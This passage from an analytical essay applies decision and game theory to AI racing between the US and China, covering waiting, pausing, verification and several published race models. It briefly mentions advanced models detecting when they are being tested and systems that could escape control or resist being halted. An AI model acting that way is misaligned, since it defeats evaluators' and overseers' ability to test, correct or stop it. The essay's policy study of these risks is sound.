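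The worked example makes the objection more precise. Waiting loses 15, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a bad system, multiplied by the loss of 300, is greater than 15, which requires a chance above 5%. If the loss is 3,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and at 30,000 it falls to 0.05%. Nobody can tell whether the true chance is 0.05% or a tenth of that. Once the imagined loss is large enough, the case for waiting depends on a guess about a tiny probability, and an opponent of waiting can respond with a guess about an equally terrible defeat.

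Rendall and colleagues answer that something hard to imagine may still be likely. They quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI posed a large risk to human survival or that it posed none. If she is right, confidently dismissing the risk is as speculative as confidently predicting doom.

A more modest answer to the sceptics is that a speculative danger can justify an investigation long before it justifies stopping. Teller's fear about the atmosphere was speculative and turned out to be wrong, but investigating it took only the time of a few theorists while everyone else carried on working. The dangers of AI are harder to investigate because there is no settled theory like nuclear physics from which to calculate an answer, so investigators may study the problem for years and still disagree.

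### Would waiting teach anything?

If a year of waiting yielded no information, it would be worth 5 in the example, less than fielding now. Suppose instead that a year of testing catches a bad system with probability s and never rejects a good one. Waiting is then worth 5 + 60s, so it beats fielding now if the tests catch more than a quarter of bad systems. The tests have to be better if there is a rival in the race. If they catch half of bad systems, waiting remains worthwhile only while the rival's chance of winning that year is below 6%, compared with 16% for perfect tests. Tests of AI may fall well short of perfection, since the latest models can often detect when they are being tested.

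Fisher and Hanemann ask whether people can learn without taking the step they are unsure about. A company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal value of wild plants without anyone clearing the land. Fisher and Hanemann agree that the case for some development is stronger where only development produces the information, though a small amount may be enough.

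Researchers can learn some things about AI without deploying anything new, by studying the inner workings of existing models, improving tests and practising shutting systems down. But they may not be able to learn whether a system helps soldiers in the field, or how a much more capable model behaves, without building or using it.

The obvious compromise is a small trial. Suppose the government can learn whether the system is good only by using it, and fields it at a tenth of full scale for a year. The loss from a bad system is then 30 instead of 300, and the delay loses 13.5 in benefits because a tenth of the users already have the system. The trial is worth 60.5, three times as much as fielding the system everywhere at once. But this assumes that a smaller trial does less damage. If a bad system would escape control even from a small trial, the loss is the full 300 and the trial is worth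 only 6.5. The government would have to learn about such a system from weaker models or research, and those lessons may not carry over.

How long the learning takes also matters. In the example, where each year of delay costs 15, even a complete answer is worth waiting at most four years for. Barnett and Scher think researchers might need decades to be justifiably confident that advanced AI was safe. With a loss of 300, waiting 20 years would be worthwhile only if each year cost less than 3. They would reply that extinction is far worse than anything the example allows for, which would rule out fielding the system now and leave a choice between waiting and giving up on it.

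Barnett and Scher also want governments to build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work everywhere. This is similar to holding an option, since a government can build the switch before deciding whether to use it. The switch would need other countries' cooperation, and it would have to be ready before anyone built a system that could resist being halted.

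For systems that people can still control, a government may gain more from making mistakes reversible than from waiting. In the example, the ability to withdraw a bad system at a loss of 20 raises the value of fielding now from 20 to 76. Without a rival, that is only 11 more than the value of waiting. If the rival has a 10% chance of winning within the year, the value of waiting falls to 37, which is 39 less than fielding now with the ability to withdraw. Backup systems, staff who can still do the work by hand, and contracts that let engineers quickly disable a faulty model all become more valuable as the race gets closer.

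## When both sides hurry: models of racing and restraint

The calculations so far have treated the rival's behaviour as fixed. In practice China would react to an American crash programme, and the United States to a Chinese one, so each government's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory is the study of such choices.

The earlier numerical example extends to two governments that each choose between hurry and care. Winning is again worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −k. A disaster hits both sides. The risk of disaster is 4% if both take care, 10% if one hurries and 13% if both do. If there is no disaster, a government that hurries alone wins 70% of the time, and each is equally likely to win if both make the same choice. The table gives the expected value to one government.

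| | Rival takes care | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Take care | 0.48 − 0.04k | 0.27 − 0.10k |
| Hurry | 0.63 − 0.10k | 0.435 − 0.13k |

Against a careful rival, hurrying is better if k is below 2.5, as before. Against a rival that hurries, the threshold rises to 5.5, because the rival's haste already creates most of the extra risk and a second hurried programme adds only three percentage points to it.

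If k is below 2.5, each government hurries whatever the other does, and both do worse than if both had taken care. When k is 1, each gets 0.305 instead of 0.44. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who both confess even though both would be better off keeping quiet.

If k is between 2.5 and 5.5, each government prefers care if the other takes care and haste if the other hurries. In this trust dilemma, mutual care and mutual haste are both stable, because neither government can gain by changing course alone. When k is 3, a government should take care only if it is at least 71% sure that its rival will. That threshold falls to a third when k is 4 and to about 9% when k is 5. If k is above 5.5, care is better whatever the rival does.

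The two governments may also disagree about k, and a race can start even if only one of them takes the danger lightly. Suppose American leaders put k at 2 and Chinese leaders put it at 4. The Americans hurry whatever the Chinese do, and the Chinese, who would have preferred that both sides take care, hurry in response.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing are mistaken to treat the pace of AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's *Manhattan Trap* implies that it is a trust dilemma instead. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These answers don't settle which dilemma applies,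 because mutual restraint beats mutual haste in both, and people in either could honestly give them. The harder question is whether they would keep to a pause if they could break it without anyone noticing.

### When knowing more makes a race riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential early model of an AI race. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is the enmity between them.

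Enmity converts directly into k. The drop from victory to defeat is e and the drop from defeat to disaster is 1 − e, so k is (1 − e)/e. At the maximum enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster and k is 0. The formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No team knows any team's ability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, k = 0 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
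| Two teams, k = 1 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, k = 9 | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Five teams, k = 0 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the first row, ignorance makes the race perfectly safe. Suppose one of two ignorant teams lowers its safety by one percentage point. Its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it also runs an extra point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of a safe win by half a point. The two effects cancel, so the team gains nothing by lowering its safety.

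Two teams that know each other's abilities can work out exactly how much safety they would have to give up to change the result. If the second team is 0.1 behind, it can overtake by giving up slightly more than 0.1 of safety. The leader then has to give up some too, and this continues until the second team no longer finds the risk worthwhile. At maximum enmity, the leader's safety ends up equal to its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means a 90% risk of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more would be safe.

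The paper's best-known result, that openness makes the race more dangerous, depends on how bad the teams consider defeat compared with disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that sharing everything can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low. With two teams and a μ of 2, the order reverses at a k of about 2.4. A government that thinks losing control of AI would be far worse than a Chinese victory therefore has less reason to fear openness than that result suggests, although complete ignorance is still safest in the model.

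The last row contains an argument for a state-led project. More teams usually mean more danger, so merging several American laboratories into one could make the race safer, provided it didn't draw in new rivals or increase enmity with the existing rival.

In this model the highest score always wins, but Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Their "decisiveness" parameter measures how reliably the better performer wins. A competitor with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 98% of the time if it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

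Luck also changes the effect of information. Two states that learn about each other compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the first effect is stronger unless decisiveness is high, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge.

They expect high decisiveness when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and low decisiveness when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. Detailed knowledge of a rival's progress could be dangerous if AGI needs only larger versions of today's models, but it would probably do more good than harm if AGI needs a new discovery. Scaling laws are some evidence for the first possibility, but they can't rule out the second.

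### The suicide region

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance scholar David Tan (2026) argues that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI, even if the disaster would kill everyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth 50 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs 10, it has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 400 in a disaster.

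- A government that deploys first can expect 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 400 − 10 = −50.
- A government that lets its rival deploy first can expect −0.2 × 400 = −80.

It therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss. If the disaster cost 800 instead, the two results would be −130 and −160. Going first would still be better by 30, because the expected cost of the disaster is the same in both cases.

Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 12.5, where going first becomes better than going second, to 112.5, where deployment becomes worthwhile in its own right. A disaster of 800 raises the upper limit to 212.5 but leaves the lower limit at 12.5, so a worse disaster makes more deployments irrational for the world without preventing any.

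The disaster cancels out of the comparison only because the government that waits faces the same 20% risk as the one that deploys. The comparison omits the case where both wait, which would be worth 0 in the example, more than either alternative. Tan defends the omission by saying his model describes a race already under way, in which the rival's acceleration is a given. He contrasts it with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, in which governments choose before the race begins and mutual restraint is stable if the disaster is severe enough.

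This assumption matters a great deal in the two-by-two game. If a second hurried programme added nothing to the risk, a government facing a hurrying rival would hurry however large k was, as Tan predicts. But it would still take care against a careful rival if k was above 2.5. The result would be a trust dilemma, which the two sides might escape if each could be sure that the other would take care. Tan's argument is strongest in the last days of a race, when a rival is about to deploy and nobody can stop it, and much weaker when the race has several years to run.

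He also considers governments that each believe they are the safer developer. Suppose American leaders think their own system has an 80% chance of being safe and a Chinese one only 70%. Their expected loss if China deploys first rises from 80 to 120, and the advantage of going first rises from 30 to 70. The size of the disaster no longer cancels out of the comparison, so a worse disaster gives them more reason to hurry. If Chinese leaders also believe their own system is safer, at least one side is wrong and both speed up. This may be the most realistic part of the paper, since the people who fear AI most can persuade themselves that racing protects everyone.

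Tan suggests two remedies. A developer could put up a large deposit, which it would lose if it deployed a system without independent certification, or the winner could promise the loser a share of the gains. In the example, a share of about 47% would delay deployment until it was worthwhile for the two sides combined. Both remedies are easier to imagine for companies than for countries. No court could seize a deposit from a superpower, and a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share anything.

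### A pause out of self-interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a government would pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, two states each choose to pause or race. Racing gives a state an advantage, but its victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while victory by a state that pauses carries none. In a winner-takes-all race, the paper's measure of how bad a catastrophe would be is the same as k.

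When the two states are equally capable and luck plays a small part, a racing state beats a pausing one about 82% of the time. Under the paper's formulas, each state pauses if its rival does when k is above about 1.6, and pauses regardless of its rival when k is above about 8.9. Between those values, the states face a trust dilemma. The two-by-two game has the same pattern, but with a narrower middle range.

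Both thresholds fall if winning matters less, to about 0.8 and 5.9 when the loser keeps 30% of what a safe winner gets. They also fall, to 0.8 and 2.2, when luck plays twice as large a part. Roussel and colleagues describe the luck parameter as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it only makes the winner harder to predict. Raising it therefore makes the race less decisive, and its effect is consistent with the finding that decisive races are usually more dangerous.

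An unequal race brings a different problem, because a responsible leader that pauses can give a reckless follower a better chance of winning. Suppose the leader's advantage is slightly larger than what a state gains by racing, so that the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both pause. If k is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the other state does, because it is likely to win anyway. The follower races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. This is a reasonable worry for Washington if China is several months behind, and an argument for making any American pause conditional.

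The model's assumptions favour pausing in one respect. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them gets the full prize with no risk. This fits a short delay that solves the safety problem, but a moratorium lasting decades would withhold the prize from everybody and might leave some risk at the end. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single decision-maker, although they recognise that American presidents face elections every four years and may care more about the next one than about a distant catastrophe. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper had not been peer reviewed as of May 2026.

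### Rivals who can watch and respond

In these models, each side makes one choice, but real governments and companies make many and can change course when they see what a rival is doing. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, study this in two papers. They model companies that want profits, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies advance at the same speed until one decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced company has got. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a predictable point. At that point, a company left racing alone would prefer to stop, so the first to stop knows that the other will follow.

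Slow detection can undermine this logic. A company that stops still earns profits from the technology it has built, but it loses ground for as long as its rival carries on. If news of a stop travels too slowly, both may keep going indefinitely, which makes disaster certain eventually. Doubt about the rival has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh let each company suspect that the other is a type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every stable outcome ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, stopping immediately is a stable outcome, but so is racing to disaster.

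Better monitoring can backfire at that middling level. When a company can quickly find out that its rival has stopped, it has less to lose by waiting for the rival to stop first, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring solves the problem, because a company that stops can count on its rival to respond promptly.

The later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models companies that can slow down and speed up again. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the institutions that use it, advances at a steady rate. Development is dangerous only while the leading company is beyond that threshold. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to race past it.

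- If the danger is low, the companies can't sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety.
- At an intermediate level, racing and keeping pace with safety are both stable, as in a trust dilemma.
- If the danger is high, keeping pace is stable and a policy of always racing is not.

In one example, safety advances half as fast as a racing company, and the two boundaries between these cases are at hazard rates of 0.5 and 1. If safety advanced at 90% of racing speed and nothing else changed, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain because companies give up less by waiting for it. A government could therefore help slow a race by funding safety research, without telling companies to slow down.

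The strategy that sustains restraint works only near the threshold. Two tied companies that have gone slightly too far both pause until safety catches up. If they have gone much further, they race on, because a long pause would mean giving up years of growth while the systems they had already built remained dangerous. If this is right, rivals who plan to race now and agree on limits later may find that neither still wants the agreement. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build up a lead first and use it for safety later.

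In this model, a disaster costs the companies only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if the companies also cared about harm to everyone else. Governments presumably do, at least for their own citizens, so pausing may remain worthwhile for them after it has stopped being worthwhile for companies.

### Why the models disagree

| Model | Does a worse disaster encourage restraint? | Does knowing more about rivals help? | Important assumption |
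|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Yes | Often not | The highest score always wins |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, unless small leads decide the race | Luck matters |
| Tan | No | Early on, but perhaps not near the end | Waiting doesn't reduce the risk |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes | Not modelled | A pause removes all risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh, July | Yes | Usually | Stopping is permanent |
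| Fudenberg and Koh, September | Yes | Yes | Companies can slow down and resume |

The models disagree about whether a terrible disaster deters anyone because they make different assumptions about what one side's restraint achieves. In Tan's model it achieves nothing, because the rival deploys anyway at the same risk. In the others, a side that takes care either lowers the risk itself or persuades its rival to lower it. Restraint achieves least when a rival is about to finish, so Tan and his critics could both be right about different stages of the same race.

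Nobody has fitted any of these models to data on real races, and the researchers chose most of the numbers for convenience. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers, who have no past catastrophes to base their estimates on. The models are useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a government can't use them to find the value of k or predict how its rival will behave.

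*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence about how people behave in a race. Participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate payoff, but it increased the risk of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

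Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the risk was higher, and that their attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were about as common at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%. In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, the 338 participants were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They also seemed more likely to do it when they were behind, but that result was weaker and depended on which other factors the researchers included.

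If governments behave the same way, they may slow down more when they see a rival slow down than when AI looks more dangerous. But each player risked only a setback of their own, so the experiment doesn't test what people do when a disaster would hit both sides. The players also had no advisers, legislatures or months to think.

### What restraint would require

A government needs more from verification in a prisoner's dilemma than in a trust dilemma. Inspections in a trust dilemma only have to reassure both sides, since neither wants to cheat. When both want to cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma, inspections have to remove the gain from cheating.

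Suppose both governments in the two-by-two game have agreed to take care and k is 1. Keeping the agreement is worth 0.44. Cheating is worth 0.53 if nobody notices, but only 0.305 if the rival finds out in time to hurry as well. Cheating is therefore worse than keeping the agreement if the chance of detection is above 40%. That threshold is 77% when k is 0 and only 12% when k is 2. Governments that fear a disaster can therefore rely on quite poor inspections, while those that don't would need very good ones.

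Rivals also have to detect racing early. AI companies often use models internally before releasing them, and the second Fudenberg and Koh paper examines what happens when rivals see only released models. Suppose a company that puts safety first advances half as fast as one that races, and models stay hidden for six months. A company that secretly races will be three months of full-speed work ahead by the time its rivals notice, and it may keep that lead. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint can therefore last only if the delay before release is short enough.

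Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedding evaluators from an outside organisation, such as METR, in the companies could shorten the delay. Amodei's September 2026 proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, aimed to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Its first step was also embedded evaluators, followed by industry coordination on the pace of progress and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

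Starting with evaluators fits the models, because a company can admit them without slowing down, and its rivals then have less reason to fear that it is secretly speeding up. But evaluators inside American companies would reassure Beijing only if it trusted them and could see at least some of what they found. The same is true of the external auditors promised in the White House accord.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed by mid-September, urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace frontier AI, according to Fudenberg and Koh's summary. A government could do that before deciding whether to slow down, and would then have an option it currently lacks. Fudenberg and Koh also cite critics who warn that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies and their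 profits. That concern is reasonable, since leading companies gain from rules that hold back newcomers, and it is a good reason to have someone other than those companies write the rules.

Verification could also do harm if inspectors reported how close a rival was to success. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race while both sides are far from AGI, but near the end, a government that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Armstrong and colleagues' result points to a similar danger. Both dangers come from knowing about a rival's progress, whereas an agreement depends on knowing about its conduct. Inspectors might confirm that nobody had exceeded an agreed limit on the size of training runs without revealing how well the resulting models performed. The size of a run would still give some clue to a model's abilities, but it would reveal much less than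 full access.

### Washington and Beijing

On 26 September President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News and the Associated Press. If he meant that it shouldn't brake while China speeds ahead, the two-by-two game supports him whenever k is below 5.5. If he meant that it wouldn't brake whatever China did, the statement could do harm, because in a trust dilemma a government that promises to hurry regardless gives its rival a good reason to hurry too. China probably hasn't begun racing to superintelligence, so the United States could lose by convincing it that restraint is pointless.

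He had made the remark on 26 September. The day before, following his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune. The difference may be only one of wording, but it could also mean that the two governments disagree about whether superintelligence is the problem to discuss. Neither the channel nor the talks oblige anyone to slow down.

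The incident channel might still affect the race by changing what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues think governments become readier to pause as they come to see a loss of control as more harmful, and they point to the safety summits and institutes that followed the expert warnings of 2023. Reports of serious accidents could have the same effect as those warnings. But Tan predicts that even a limited disaster would not deter anyone, because the winner would still take everything. The events of 2023 only weakly support Roussel and colleagues, since governments set up those institutes without slowing AI development. Tan's prediction, though, depends on leaders believing that the race is winner-takes-all, and an accident that showed they couldn't control the AI they were racing to build might make them doubt that the race was worth winning.

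The two governments would also have to agree on what each could check. Fermi and Rabi's proposed pledge on the hydrogen bomb needed no inspectors because other countries could detect a test from abroad. A training run is not detectable in the same way, so an AI agreement would need new methods, such as monitoring how data centres use their chips. American and Chinese engineers could develop and test these methods while both programmes continued at full speed, so a president who refuses to slow down could still agree to this work.
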